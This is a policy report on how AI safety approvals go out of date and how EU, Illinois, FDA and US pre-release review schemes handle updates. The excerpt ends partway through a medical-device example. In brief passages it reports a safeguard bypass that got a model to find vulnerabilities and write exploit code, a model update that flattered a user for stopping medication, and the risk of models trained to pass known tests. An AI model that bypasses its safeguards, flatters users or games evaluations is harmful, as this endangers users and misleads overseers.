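# Re-certifying AI systems when safety methods change faster than reviews

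## What a safety approval covers and how it goes out of date

A safety approval is a decision by a regulator or legally authorised assessor that a company may sell or use a product because it meets stated safety requirements. Aircraft and medical devices have long needed such approvals, and a manufacturer that significantly changes an approved design has to test it again. Governments are now extending this arrangement to artificial intelligence (AI), where it fits less easily. Developers update AI models within weeks, and the methods for making models safe and testing them are also changing, but the reviews that legislators have so far written into AI law happen once a year or less often. Regulators therefore have to decide how far to rely on an approval after the system or the methods have changed, and how to respond.

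A certificate is a document that records an assessor's finding that a system, process or organisation meets a standard. An assessor is anyone, public or private, who examines a system for a certificate or an approval. Re-certification is a new assessment of something that already holds an approval, because it has changed or its certificate has expired. The review cycle is the time from one assessment to the next, including the time the assessment takes. A safeguard is any measure that lowers the risk from an AI system. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amends the EU's main AI law, gives the examples of cleaning the training data, training a model to refuse certain requests, filtering its output, restricting its use and detecting abuse.

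### What an assessor certifies

The EU AI Act of 2024 shows what goes into an approval. Its strictest rules apply to "high-risk" systems, which include AI in products already covered by the EU safety laws listed in Annex I, such as medical devices, and AI for certain sensitive uses listed in Annex III, such as biometric identification or the administration of justice. Before such a system goes on sale, its provider, usually the developer, must complete a conformity assessment. The European Commission's *Article 3* defines this as the process of demonstrating whether a high-risk system fulfils the Act's requirements. Those requirements include risk management, data quality, documentation, logging, human oversight, accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. The provider can carry out some assessments itself, but others require a notified body, a private organisation that an EU member state has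 designated for the work.

The European Commission's *Annex VII* sets out the procedure for notified bodies. The body examines the provider's quality management system, meaning its procedures for designing, developing and testing AI, and then the technical documentation of the particular AI system. It may ask for more tests, and must run adequate tests itself if the provider's do not satisfy it. Where relevant, it gets full access to the training and testing data. It gets access to the trained model only on a reasoned request, after all other reasonable means of checking have proved insufficient. If the system passes, the body issues a certificate that identifies the system and the provider, and gives the examination's conclusions and any conditions on the certificate's validity.

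The assessor therefore vouches that a named version, in a stated use, met stated requirements when it was tested. This is a much narrower claim than "the system is safe". The stated use includes the context and conditions that the provider gives in its instructions and sales material. Software assessed for reading adults' chest X-rays is not approved for reading children's, even if the hospital runs the same file.

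The version named in an approval is hard to define. In *Update Opacity*, a philosophical paper on how changes to AI systems affect users, Ferrario and Hatherley (2026) point out that a system's outputs depend on much besides the model, including data pipelines, decision thresholds, other software and the interface. Two copies of apparently the same system can also behave differently at different sites because local data or update schedules differ. Ferrario and Hatherley interpret the AI Act as, in effect, a legal test of when a changed system still counts as the same one.

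### Three ways an approval goes out of date

A safety approval most obviously goes out of date when the system itself changes, as when a developer retrains a model. In 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, and withdrew the update because it flattered users. *Proportional oversight for AI model updates can boost AI adoption*, an article summarising research by the Future Society, a policy non-profit, reports that when one user wrote that they had stopped taking medication, the model replied that it was proud of them. If a company had built a mental-health assistant on GPT-4o and tested it only before the update, its results would not have covered the version its customers were then using.

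The same research suggests how common such changes are. The researchers read 143 changelogs (developers' published notes on updates) from Anthropic, DeepMind, Meta, Mistral and OpenAI, dated between October 2023 and January 2025. They judged that 61.1% of the updates could increase systemic risk, through new features, greater capability or wider deployment, and that only 4.8% focused on improving safety and security. These are judgements about what an update might do, and the researchers did not observe any resulting harm. They also compared benchmark scores. On average, the updated models were 10.2% more accurate than their first releases on graduate-level questions and 32.3% more accurate on mathematical reasoning, so a capability test of the first release would have understated what later versions could do.

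An approval can also go out of date when the system stays the same but its users or the threats to it change. Suppose a hospital buys a diagnostic model that performed well in tests on local patients. Over the next few years, the population ages and the hospital replaces its scanners, and the unchanged model makes more mistakes. Similarly, attackers may find a new way around a filter that stopped every trick known at the time of the assessment. Freezing the system therefore does not preserve the approval's value. Ferrario and Hatherley reject a halt to updates because a model that never changes becomes less suited to its conditions as they change.

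In the remaining case, neither the system nor its surroundings change, but better safeguards or tests appear. The EU's Digital Omnibus contains an example, although it is a ban rather than an approval scheme. From December 2026 it bans certain AI systems that can generate intimate images of identifiable people without their consent, unless the provider has taken reasonable and adequate measures to prevent this. According to the explanatory recital, such measures are adequate if they match the state of the art and demonstrably prevent the images or make them sufficiently unlikely. An image generator with one of the best filters available in December 2026 could fall behind the state of the art a year later, even if its code stayed the same and misuse did not rise.

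Better safeguards and better tests have different implications for an approval. A new filter on the market shows that a provider could do more for safety than it does. A new test may reveal a fault that was in the system all along, which would mean the original finding was wrong, even if no assessor could have known it at the time. Whether either should end an approval depends partly on whether the law sets a fixed standard or one that changes over time.

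An approval goes out of date when the evidence behind it no longer describes the current system, its use or the state of knowledge. The system may have become better or worse in the meantime, so an outdated approval does not mean that the system is unsafe. For example, if a provider repairs a dangerous flaw, the new version has not been assessed, but it is probably safer than the certified one. A current certificate does not guarantee safety either, and the AI Act provides for certified systems that no longer meet its requirements. A notified body that finds such a system must suspend, withdraw or restrict the certificate, unless the provider corrects the problem by a deadline the body sets.

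### How updates and reviews compare in time

The Future Society's sample contains 143 updates published by five developers over sixteen months, an average of roughly one update per developer every 17 days. This is a historical rate, and it counts only the updates in that sample.

Two laws set review intervals. Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) requires large developers of frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models of their time, to hire an independent auditor every year. *Article 44* of the EU AI Act limits the validity of notified bodies' certificates to five years for AI systems under Annex I and four years for those under Annex III. A provider can have a certificate extended by up to the same period each time, but only after a re-assessment.

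| Event | Interval | Updates by one developer in that time, at the 2023–2025 rate |
|---|---|---|
| Update to a general-purpose model | about 17 days on average | 1 |
| Independent audit under Illinois SB 315 | 1 year, from 2028 | about 21 |
| Expiry of an EU certificate, Annex III system | at most 4 years | about 85 |
| Expiry of an EU certificate, Annex I system | at most 5 years | about 107 |

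The last column needs careful reading because changelogs record small changes as well as large ones. One entry in the sample, for example, was the launch of Google's Gemini app on iPhones. The EU certificates also cover high-risk systems, not general-purpose models as such, so the two timetables apply together only where a provider builds a high-risk product on someone else's model.

Checks also take place during the four or five years before a certificate expires. Under Annex VII, the provider must tell the notified body about any change that could affect the system's compliance or its intended purpose. The body then decides whether the change needs a new conformity assessment or only a supplement to the existing certificate. (A new assessment is due after a "substantial modification", roughly an unforeseen change that affects compliance or alters the purpose.) The body must also audit the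 provider's quality management system periodically, although the annex sets no interval. Problems that these checks miss may not be caught until the certificate expires, which can be years later.

Many systems will never have an expiry date. The European Commission's *Article 43* requires providers of systems in seven of the eight Annex III categories to assess their own systems without a notified body, so they receive no certificate that could expire. Biometrics is the exception, but even there a provider that has fully applied the official technical standards may choose self-assessment. The four-year limit therefore applies to only a small part of the field, unless the Commission uses its power to require notified bodies for the other categories. Self-assessed systems still need a new assessment after a substantial modification. But no expiry date triggers a reassessment if the system stays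 the same while its users, the threats or the available tests change.

### Where reviews are mandatory

Most of these duties do not bind anyone yet. The AI Act's original timetable, which Mishcon de Reya's *Article 113* reproduces, would have applied the high-risk rules from 2 August 2026, and from 2 August 2027 for AI in products under Annex I. According to the European Union's published text, the Digital Omnibus delayed the requirements and the providers' duties by sixteen months for Annex III systems, to 2 December 2027, and by twelve months for Annex I systems, to 2 August 2028. Legislators attributed the delay to late technical standards and late national arrangements for conformity assessments.

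The postponement covers only the first three sections of the relevant chapter. The articles on conformity assessment and certificates are in the fifth, so the rules for issuing certificates already formally apply, but the requirements a system must meet to get one do not. A high-risk system already on the market when the duties begin falls under the Act only if its design changes significantly after that date, although systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. A privately used system whose design never changes significantly may therefore never need an assessment under the Act.

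Illinois has gone further than California and New York, the other two US states with comparable laws, by requiring independent audits, according to *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), a summary by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine. The governor of Illinois signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. The audits start on 1 January 2028, or 90 days after a developer first qualifies if that is later. A developer qualifies if it has trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, counting later fine-tuning, and it and its affiliates had revenues above $500 million in the previous year.

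Unlike an EU certificate, the Illinois audit covers whether the developer has complied with the Act, including its own published safety framework, and whether its internal controls work. The auditor and developer must not have a financial interest in each other, the fee must not depend on the findings, and the developer must publish a redacted copy of the report within 30 days of receiving it. The auditor does not pass or fail individual model versions, and the audit clause does not make any release conditional on the result. For individual versions, the Act relies on disclosure. A large developer that deploys a new or substantially modified frontier model must publish summaries of its own risk assessments and state to what extent outside evaluators took part. The Illinois General Assembly left it to each developer to describe in its framework how it decides that a modification is substantial.

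As of October 2026, none of these three states requires frontier developers to undergo an independent audit, and the EU's high-risk requirements are not yet in force. Outside testing that a developer arranges in those states is voluntary unless another law requires it. Medical AI is the main exception, because medical device regulators already review such software and have begun to write rules for its updates.

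### Five positions

Regulators, researchers and developers disagree about how to close the gap between updates and reviews, and their proposals fall into five groups. One is to review every significant change before the new version goes into use. Another is to approve a plan of future changes along with the original system, so the developer can make them without further approval. Some would approve the developer's safety process and leave individual versions to the developer, as the Illinois audit largely does. Others want outside assessors to keep working between approvals, with continuing access to the developer's models and records. And some would issue no safety certificates for AI at all, because they think present methods cannot support the assurance a certificate gives.

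## Reviewing every significant change again

Under the most demanding of the five positions, a significantly changed system must be assessed as if it were new. The developer submits the new version, an assessor examines it, and customers get it only if it passes. The European Parliament and Council are the rule's most important supporters because they adopted a form of it in the EU's AI Act. They limited it to high-risk systems and significant changes, which leaves open which changes count as significant and who decides.

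### The case for a fresh review

After a developer retrains a system, an assessor's old test results describe a version that customers no longer use. The developer may have good reasons to think the change is harmless, but this is only a prediction until someone tests the new version.

*High-Risk AI Systems and the Problem of Identity* (Ferrario, 2026) describes a certified system that sorts a hospital's emergency patients into high and low priority. When an outbreak of respiratory disease changes the mix of patients, the provider retrains the model overnight for about a month. It also adds constraints to reduce differences between age groups, and a feature that explains a result by stating what would have changed it. The hospital's own engineers make further changes outside the provider's direct oversight. Accuracy stays stable, and the provider insists it is the same system. But clinicians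 notice that the explanations no longer help in conversations with patients' families, and many of them want a full re-assessment despite the cost. Whether to re-assess matters well beyond this hospital because the provider has licensed the system to twelve institutions in the country.

The provider in this example was right about accuracy but missed a fault that mattered to users. Ferrario proposes that a system remains the same only if its function, the set of requirements that define its proper working, and the level at which it meets them all stay the same. By that rule, the new constraints and explanations made the triage system a different system, unless the provider had settled them in advance. Ferrario offers the rule as an aid to auditors and does not claim to have tested it as a compliance procedure. Read strictly, the rule would also require a new assessment whenever a system improved,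 because the level would have changed.

Developers also have a reason to judge their own changes leniently. Hatheway (2026), in *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models*, objects that the companies racing to ship AI products also decide whether those products are safe, whereas drug makers must run clinical trials under a framework set by the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA). Hatheway proposes that independent laboratories test AI systems before and after deployment, but does not discuss a new review after each change. The objection still applies to updates, because deciding whether an update is significant is also a safety judgement. A developer that classes an update as minor can release it at once, while one that classes it as significant may have to wait months.

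Some systems change without anyone issuing an update. AI agents plan and carry out series of actions with outside tools such as email or payment software. An agent that accumulates memories and adjusts to feedback may gradually come to behave differently from the version its provider tested. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026) concludes that a high-risk agent cannot currently meet the AI Act's requirements if its behaviour drifts in ways nobody can trace. A regulator who accepted this would go beyond requiring a new review and keep such agents off the market until their providers could trace the drift, because otherwise nobody would know when a new review was due.

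### When the AI Act requires a new assessment

Article 3(23) of the AI Act defines a substantial modification, and a provider can apply the definition in steps. For a high-risk system already on the market or in use, the provider first checks whether the change was foreseen or planned in the initial conformity assessment. If so, the change is not substantial, and advance approval of planned changes depends on this exemption. Any other change is substantial if it has either of two effects.

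One effect is on the system's compliance with the Act's requirements for high-risk systems. *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), a paper by the information systems professor Daniel Schnurr for the Centre on Regulation in Europe (CERRE), a Brussels think tank, gives the examples of retraining a system on new data that alters its accuracy for different groups of people, and adding functions that let it use outside tools and act with more autonomy. The other effect is a change to the intended purpose that the assessment covered. Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft were among the CERRE members that gave support or input to the paper's series, but CERRE attributes the views to the author alone.

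If a change has either effect, Article 43(4) requires a new conformity assessment, as if the provider were launching a new system. If a customer or another third party made the change, that party becomes the provider and takes on this duty. A company that buys a hiring tool and substantially alters it can therefore take on the legal obligations of an AI developer.

The new assessment can build on earlier work. Under the Commission's 2022 Blue Guide, a non-binding guide to EU product rules, a manufacturer does not have to rerun tests or write new documentation for aspects that the modification left unaffected, CERRE reports. If a provider redesigns the screen on which a radiologist reads a result, for example, its earlier tests of the image analysis can stand. A provider may be able to reuse much less after retraining a model, because it first has to show which behaviours the retraining did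 not change, and rerunning the old tests may be the only reliable way to do that.

The Act is also unclear about how to treat improvements. Its test is whether a change has "affected" compliance, and a change can affect compliance for the better. CERRE's proposed list of changes that may alter a system's risks, and thus its compliance, includes changes to safeguards, such as reconfiguring a filter, replacing guardrails or moving a safety threshold. An improvement in safety could therefore prompt a review.

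One reason to review every significant change again is that a change meant to make a system safer can have harmful side effects. Suppose the vendor of a hiring tool adds a filter that removes health information from applications, so that the model cannot rank anyone lower for an illness. If the filter also deletes applicants' explanations of career gaps, people who have been ill might rank lower than before. The vendor would miss this if it tested only whether the filter removes health information.

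The Blue Guide supports a narrower reading. Its criteria for a substantial modification include a change in the nature of the hazard or an increase in risk, so an update that only lowered the risk would not qualify. It also treats software updates and repairs as maintenance, but only if they do not affect compliance, so the same ambiguity remains. A provider with an urgent fix could reasonably conclude that the fix is a substantial modification or that it is not. If the provider waits for legal advice, its users keep the faulty version in the meantime.

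The Commission has promised guidelines on substantial modification, but CERRE still described them as forthcoming in June 2026. The draft guidelines that the Commission published on 19 May instead cover which systems are high-risk. According to the law firm Slaughter and May, the consultation on that draft ran until 23 June and the Commission had set no formal date for adopting it. CERRE suggests that the guidelines on modification should list changes that do and do not qualify as substantial. It points to EU guidance on medical devices, which uses examples and a flowchart to sort software changes. It also points to draft guidance on the Cyber Resilience Act, an EU security law for digital products with a very similar definition of substantial modification.

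Providers have some time, since the high-risk duties do not start until December 2027 at the earliest. But a company designing a system now has to decide which future changes its first assessment should cover, and it has to do so before it knows which changes the Commission will count as significant.

### A hiring system and five changes to it

To illustrate the difficulty, CERRE describes a retailer that buys an AI system for screening job applications. The system has passed a conformity assessment for ranking outside candidates against a competency profile for entry-level retail jobs. The retailer's human resources department then reconfigures it to evaluate existing employees for promotion, using performance reviews and attendance records, which the model was not trained or validated on. The department also adds a feature that analyses candidates' videos and recommends whether they suit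 the job. CERRE thinks these changes are likely to be a substantial modification if the first assessment did not anticipate them. The system now has a different purpose, which the Act also lists as high-risk, and the new data and functions may change both its performance and its risks.

CERRE then describes four smaller changes and leaves their classification open. In one, the retailer adds no data or functions but starts using the system for every job it advertises. The system still ranks outside applicants, so it stays within one listed use. But the assessment covered a profile for entry-level work, and a ranking that suits shop assistants may fail for accountants. CERRE considers an expansion within one listed use more ambiguous than a move to another, and asks the Commission to say how large an expansion has to be to count as significant.

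Routine retraining instead raises the question of whether compliance requires a new assessment. The HR department might periodically retrain the model on the latest twelve months of applications. The kind of data would stay the same, but the model's relative accuracy across demographic groups could shift slightly. If the first assessment described this retraining and set limits on how far results could move, the department probably doesn't need a new one. Otherwise, someone has to test for the shift to find out whether an assessment is due, and that testing is a large part of an assessment.

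The department could also use the vendor's settings to change the scoring weights and lower the cut-off for the shortlist. The code and training data would stay the same, but different people would get interviews. A regulator who looked only for new model versions would miss this change. The vendor is best placed to handle this case, because it built the settings and could have tested the range it allows.

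In the last variant, the vendor replaces the general-purpose model underneath the system with a newer one, and the accuracy of the system's predictions changes significantly. Of the four changes, this one has the strongest case for being considered substantial, although CERRE again says the answer depends on what the first assessment anticipated. It may also be the hardest for the vendor to control, because the company that supplies the underlying model decides when to update it. The developers in the Future Society's sample updated their models about every 17 days.

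In all of these cases, the answer depends on how broadly the provider described its system at the start. CERRE notes that providers have a strategic choice, because a broad first assessment covers more of the later changes. The strictness of the European rule therefore depends on the first assessment, and a provider whose assessor accepts a vague description may avoid new reviews for years.

The rule also provides less independent review than it appears to. Hiring systems fall into one of the seven Annex III categories in which providers assess their own systems, so a substantial modification leads to another self-assessment. If the retailer made the change, it would assess its own work. This meets the demand for evidence about the new version, but it doesn't answer the objection that companies should not be the only judges of their own systems.

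The test could miss two kinds of change even if everyone applied it correctly. One is a long series of small updates, none of them substantial, that together produce a very different system. CERRE suggests that the Commission consider checking periodically whether such updates add up to a substantial modification, but warns that this would increase the compliance burden.

The other arises when several systems depend on one another. In CERRE's example, a hospital uses one AI system to estimate each patient's surgical risk and a second, on the ward, to raise the alarm if a patient deteriorates. The alarm's thresholds depend on the risk score. When the first vendor recalibrates its system and makes it more accurate for elderly patients, the meaning of the scores changes slightly. The alarm may then perform worse than it did when the second vendor tested it, even though nobody has changed it.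 A review of the updated system alone could find a clear improvement and miss the effect on the alarm.

### How long outside reviews take

Several regulators already review changed products, and their experience gives some idea of the delays to expect. In the United States, most moderate-risk medical devices reach the market through a 510(k) submission, in which the manufacturer shows the FDA that its device is substantially equivalent to one already legally on sale. The manufacturer has to file again before making a change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. Under its agreement with the device industry for fiscal years 2023 to 2027, the FDA aims to decide 95% of submissions within 90 days, not counting the time the manufacturer takes to answer questions. Including that time, the goal for submissions received since October 2024 is an average of 112 calendar days. These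 are targets, and a difficult submission can take much longer.

The FDA offers faster routes for some changes. A manufacturer that modifies its own device can file a Special 510(k) if well-established methods are enough to evaluate the change, and the FDA aims to decide these within 30 days. For a software change made only to strengthen cybersecurity, the manufacturer can generally decide on its own that no new submission is needed, if it finds no other effect on the device and documents its reasoning.

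European reviews of medical devices have been slower. In the Commission's surveys of notified bodies under the current device regulation, a first certificate covering both the quality system and the product has commonly taken more than a year. Later changes do not always require repeating the whole procedure. If a notified body has certified a device's technical documentation, it can examine a change and issue a supplement to the certificate. A national authority may also allow a device onto its market before the assessment is complete if public health or patient safety urgently requires it. Article 46 of the AI Act contains a similar exception for high-risk AI.

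The closest parallel to a safety fix for an AI model comes from encryption. US federal agencies that encrypt sensitive information must use cryptographic modules validated under a federal standard, currently FIPS 140-3. An accredited laboratory tests the module, and a joint American and Canadian programme reviews the laboratory's report before issuing a certificate for a specific version. Recently, this process has often taken more than a year.

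Suppose a researcher finds a flaw in a validated module and the vendor repairs it within a week. The repaired module is a different version, so the certificate no longer covers it. The agency can keep the certified module with a known flaw or install the safer one without a valid certificate. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which helps run the programme, has acknowledged this dilemma and blamed slow manual work in the validation process.

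The programme has a separate route for repairing publicly catalogued vulnerabilities. The laboratory focuses on the requirements that the repair affects, and the reviewers give the submission priority. This shortens the wait, but the vendor still has to go through a laboratory and a government review while attackers may already know about the flaw.

None of these times transfers directly to AI. Reviewers of a hiring system do not have to consider surgical implants, and they can automate many of their tests. Still, the regulators in all three schemes found that they needed something quicker than the ordinary review. An AI regulator could similarly let a provider install an urgent safety fix at once, on condition that it notifies the assessor and submits test results soon afterwards. The provider would decide for itself that the change was a fix, but the assessor would check that decision shortly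 after.

### The workload of repeated reviews

Suppose a developer releases a new version every 30 days and each review takes 90 days. If the developer submits version 1 on day 0, the assessor approves it on day 90, when versions 2, 3 and 4 are already awaiting approval. If customers may use only approved versions, their software is always between 90 and 120 days old, and every repair reaches them 90 days after the developer finished it.

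Suppose also that each review takes 60 assessor-days, where an assessor-day is one person's work for a day. Twelve reviews a year would then take 720 assessor-days for a single product, compared with 180 if the assessor reviewed one release in four. The Blue Guide's rule could also reduce the total. If the assessor had to repeat only a third of the work each time, twelve reviews would take 240 assessor-days.

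| Policy | Reviews a year | Assessor-days a year |
|---|---|---|
| Full review of every release | 12 | 720 |
| Review of every release, repeating a third of the work | 12 | 240 |
| Full review of one release in four | 3 | 180 |

In this illustrative example, the backlog and the 90-day delay are separate problems, though they are easy to confuse. Hiring more assessors, if enough qualified people exist, would prevent a backlog. It would not remove the delay unless they could divide up the work on each version, and some of that work, such as waiting for the developer to answer questions, can't be divided.

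The saving from reviewing one release in four depends on what the developer does with the other three. If it holds them back, customers may wait four months for an improvement, plus the time for the review. If it releases them without review, someone has to decide correctly each month that the new version does not need one, which is the same decision the European test leaves unclear.

Recent releases suggest that the example is plausible. Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026, and its product page *Claude Fable 5.2* shows that the company has since replaced the model with version 5.1 and then version 5.2. By early October, Anthropic had released two successors in four months, an average interval of two months or less. A 90-day review of each version would have overlapped with the next.

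### Pre-release testing in the United States in 2026

Fable 5 was also central to a change in US policy. The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) already evaluated frontier models under voluntary agreements with developers, as Hatheway notes, but in June 2026 the government also began to limit who could use new models. On 2 June, President Trump signed an executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026), which gave officials 60 days to set up a classified process for measuring the cyber capabilities of AI models. The director of the National Security Agency would decide which models were capable enough to be "covered frontier models". Developers could then choose to give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. Trump justified the order by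 citing the new national security considerations that advanced AI brings, but the order states that it does not authorise mandatory licensing or clearance of new models.

Ten days later, on 12 June, the Commerce Department nevertheless used export controls to bar all foreign nationals from Fable 5 and its less restricted version, Mythos 5, even if they were in the United States or worked for Anthropic. The company could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone. The National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* describes the directive as the first known use of US export controls against a particular frontier model, and reports that a US official confirmed it.

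The government gave few reasons at the time. Anthropic complained in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) that the government's letter contained no specific details of the security concern. The company understood that officials had learned of a way around Fable 5's safeguards. Sobhan's *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (2026) reports that the administration feared military or intelligence agencies in China, Russia and other countries might misuse advanced models.

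According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Amazon researchers found a way to get Fable 5 to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic says the danger was small because less capable models could do the same. This account comes from a company with an interest in the outcome, and the government has not published its evidence. Before the launch, Anthropic, the US and UK governments and private testers had spent thousands of hours attacking the safeguards. The bypass came to the government's attention within three days of the release, so even this extensive review had not found everything.

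The repair went through something close to a fresh review. Anthropic trained a new classifier, an automated filter that detects and blocks dangerous requests, and reports that it stops the technique in over 99% of cases. CAISI tested the old and new safeguards and, according to Anthropic, found them extremely strong. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, 18 days after imposing them. The new classifier also blocks harmless requests more often during ordinary coding, so a business that had built a product on Fable 5 would have had reason to test that product again, even though the model had become safer.

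Lifting the controls depended on Anthropic's commitments as well as on passing CAISI's tests. Sobhan reports that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's letter cited Anthropic's agreement to detect and address security risks, to cooperate with the government on protocols for its present and future models, and to report malicious activity. Lutnick kept the right to reimpose the restrictions if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its commitments. Access to the model therefore depended partly on the company's future conduct, which a test of one version cannot establish.

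OpenAI went through a less forceful version of the same process. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) reports that two White House offices asked the company to limit its next model, GPT-5.6, to a small group of government-approved partners, and calls this the first such request before a release. Reuters' *OpenAI defers public rollout of GPT-5.6* reports that officials wanted to identify threats, from cyberattacks to military misuse, before companies deploy such models widely. OpenAI complied and began a limited preview on 26 June.

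The wider release followed 13 days later, on 9 July. Holmberg (2026), in *ChatGPT creator to launch 'strongest model yet' after delay*, cites a report that the White House had cleared it after technical testing and discussions with the company. A White House official rejected that description, saying that "no such permission is required or granted" and that the companies alone decide when to release (Axios, *Trump administration lifts restrictions on OpenAI's GPT 5.6*, 2026). This may be legally correct, since OpenAI had agreed to a request. However, the government had shut off a competitor's model two weeks earlier, so OpenAI had reason to think that refusing could have consequences.

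In Hyperdimensional's *What Should Be Done*, written while GPT-5.6 was still under restriction, Dean Ball argues that the voluntary programme had become a licensing system in practice, and that nobody knew what a developer had to do to get a licence. Ball worked on AI policy in the Trump White House and accepts that the safety concerns are serious. The essay opens with a note that it does not represent the views of OpenAI, which had a stake in the matter. Ball predicts that without a standard, officials will refuse every request for a general release. He also doubts that a standard would last, and suggests that one issued immediately might be irrelevant by September.

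The prediction about refusals soon proved wrong, since the government allowed both models to return or be released within weeks. The objection about unknown requirements has held up better. By 4 August the administration had a draft framework to show companies at the White House, but Forlini reports in *White House won't publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (2026) that it had no plans to publish it. The companies at the meeting agreed to the arrangement, according to Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026), while the public and much of the industry still did not know which models it covered, what the thresholds were or who the trusted partners would be. There is a case for keeping cyber tests secret, because a developer could train a model to pass known tests and an attacker could learn from them. The case for secrecy is weaker for the thresholds and the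 procedure, which a smaller developer needs to know to plan a release.

Ball also argues against holding models back on the grounds that developers learn how to set safeguards from large-scale use. The Fable 5 episode partly supports this. Anthropic built and tested its fix while the model was offline, so it did not need public use for that. But the fix meant accepting more false alarms, and it is easier to find out which harmless requests the classifier wrongly blocks once many people are using the model. Delay is also expensive because, as Ball points out, developers recover much of a frontier model's training cost in the first few months after release, before competitors catch up.

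The American reviews took 13 and 18 days, far less than the 90 days in the example above. They were also much narrower, concentrating on security risks and not covering the accuracy, fairness or human oversight that the EU requires of a high-risk system. The reviews were of newly launched models, and the June order contains no rule on when an updated version of a covered model needs testing again. The unpublished framework may have one, but a developer outside the arrangement cannot tell whether its next update would need another review.

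## Approving planned changes in advance

An assessor can avoid many repeat reviews by examining a range of future changes together with the original system. The developer describes the changes it expects to make, how it will test them and the results a new version must reach. If the assessor accepts the plan, the developer can release each planned version once it passes the agreed tests. The FDA has authorised such plans for medical devices since 2023, and the EU's AI Act contains an exemption that could work similarly. Both assume that an update will change what the developer intended and nothing else, but recent experiments on language models cast doubt on this.

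### The case for reviewing changes once

Most approval schemes developed around products that stay the same. The Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* explains that the FDA evaluates a device at one point in time and expects it to remain largely unchanged in use. Makers that alter a product every few years can tolerate a new submission for each significant change, but makers of AI software often expect from the start to retrain it.

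Advance approval could save much of the review work. In the earlier example of a product with twelve releases a year, full reviews took 720 assessor-days. Suppose a plan covers ten of the twelve releases, and examining the plan takes as long as examining one release. The assessor would spend 60 days on the plan and 120 on the two unplanned releases, for a total of 180. Reviewing one release in four would take just as long, but with the plan the assessor would at least have examined how the developer tests the releases it didn't review. The ten planned releases would also reach customers without a 90-day wait.

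With a plan, the developer also commits to its tests before seeing the results. A company that has spent three months on a new version wants it to pass, and can usually find some measure on which it has improved. This is harder if the plan already names the test data, the measure and the pass mark. The plan also specifies which changes need a new review, which the retailer in CERRE's hiring example had to decide each time it altered its system.

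Advance approval works only for changes the developer can foresee. A maker of X-ray software can predict that it will retrain on images from new scanners, but it can describe the repair for an attack nobody has invented yet only in very general terms. An assessor who accepted those terms would be approving almost any change. The vaguer the plan is, the more the assessor is approving the developer rather than specific changes.

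### What an FDA plan contains

The FDA calls its version a predetermined change control plan (PCCP). The agency proposed the idea for AI in 2019, and Congress gave it a legal basis in December 2022. A manufacturer submits the plan with the device, and the FDA reviews both. If the FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer may legally make changes consistent with it without a further submission. The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), which is not binding, recommends that a plan describe the changes, the methods for making and testing them, and their likely impact.

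Plans are for significant changes, those that would otherwise need a new submission. For smaller changes, the manufacturer generally just keeps records. According to the FDA's 2024 edition of the same guidance, a plan can cover both changes people make by hand and those the software makes automatically as it learns.

*FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* (Brown and Szewczyk, 2025), a summary for the law firm Ballard Spahr, explains what each part should contain. The description of modifications lists specific, limited and verifiable changes, such as accepting images from additional cameras or improving accuracy for a defined group of patients. It also states how often the changes may happen, and whether they will reach every customer or adapt the device to one hospital or patient.

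The modification protocol explains how the manufacturer will carry out each change. It covers four matters:

- **Data:** where the training and test data will come from, and how the manufacturer will keep the test data away from the people training the model.
- **Retraining:** which parts of the model may change, and what will prompt a retraining.
- **Evaluation:** the study design, the measures and the pass marks, including a check that performance the manufacturer did not mean to change has not got worse.
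- **Release:** how the manufacturer will install the update, tell users about it, monitor the results and decide whether to restore the old version.

The impact assessment weighs the benefits and risks of each change, including the risk of bias. It also has to consider the changes in combination, because two changes that are harmless separately may cause harm together.

Many changes still need a new submission. A manufacturer can use the plan only if the plan lists the change and the manufacturer follows the protocol exactly. If the change isn't listed, or the new version misses a pass mark, the manufacturer has to apply the FDA's ordinary rules on modifications, which usually require a submission. Most changes to the plan itself also require a submission. A manufacturer that departs from its plan may be selling an "adulterated" or "misbranded" device, which is illegal in the United States.

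The FDA's examples show which changes a plan can cover. Under a plan, a company could retrain patient-monitoring software to reduce false alarms, but could not add a claim that the software predicts a new condition. The maker of a tool that examines skin lesions could extend it to more smartphones if their cameras meet a minimum specification, but would need a new submission to add heat imaging or to offer the tool directly to patients.

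*Regulatory and scientific frameworks for AI-driven biosensor technologies in antimicrobial resistance monitoring* warns against treating a plan as general permission for a device to keep learning by itself, take on new uses or swap its model freely. A vendor that wanted to replace the general-purpose model underlying its product, as in one of CERRE's hiring variants, would have to specify in advance what the replacement had to do and how to test it. The vendor may not be able to do this, because another company designs the replacement.

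Another rule limits how far unreviewed changes can spread through the market. If a manufacturer seeks clearance by comparing its product with an older device that had a plan, it must use the version of that device that existed before any changes under the plan. It can use an updated version only after the FDA has cleared that version separately.

### An update to lung-disease software

Fibresolve is a program that analyses chest CT scans. It helps doctors diagnose idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a scarring of the lungs with no known cause, before they resort to invasive tests such as a biopsy. Its maker, IMVARIA, developed a second version under a plan that the FDA had authorised with the original device. *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System* (Tahamtani-Omran, Kalra and colleagues, 2026), the maker's own study, reports the results.

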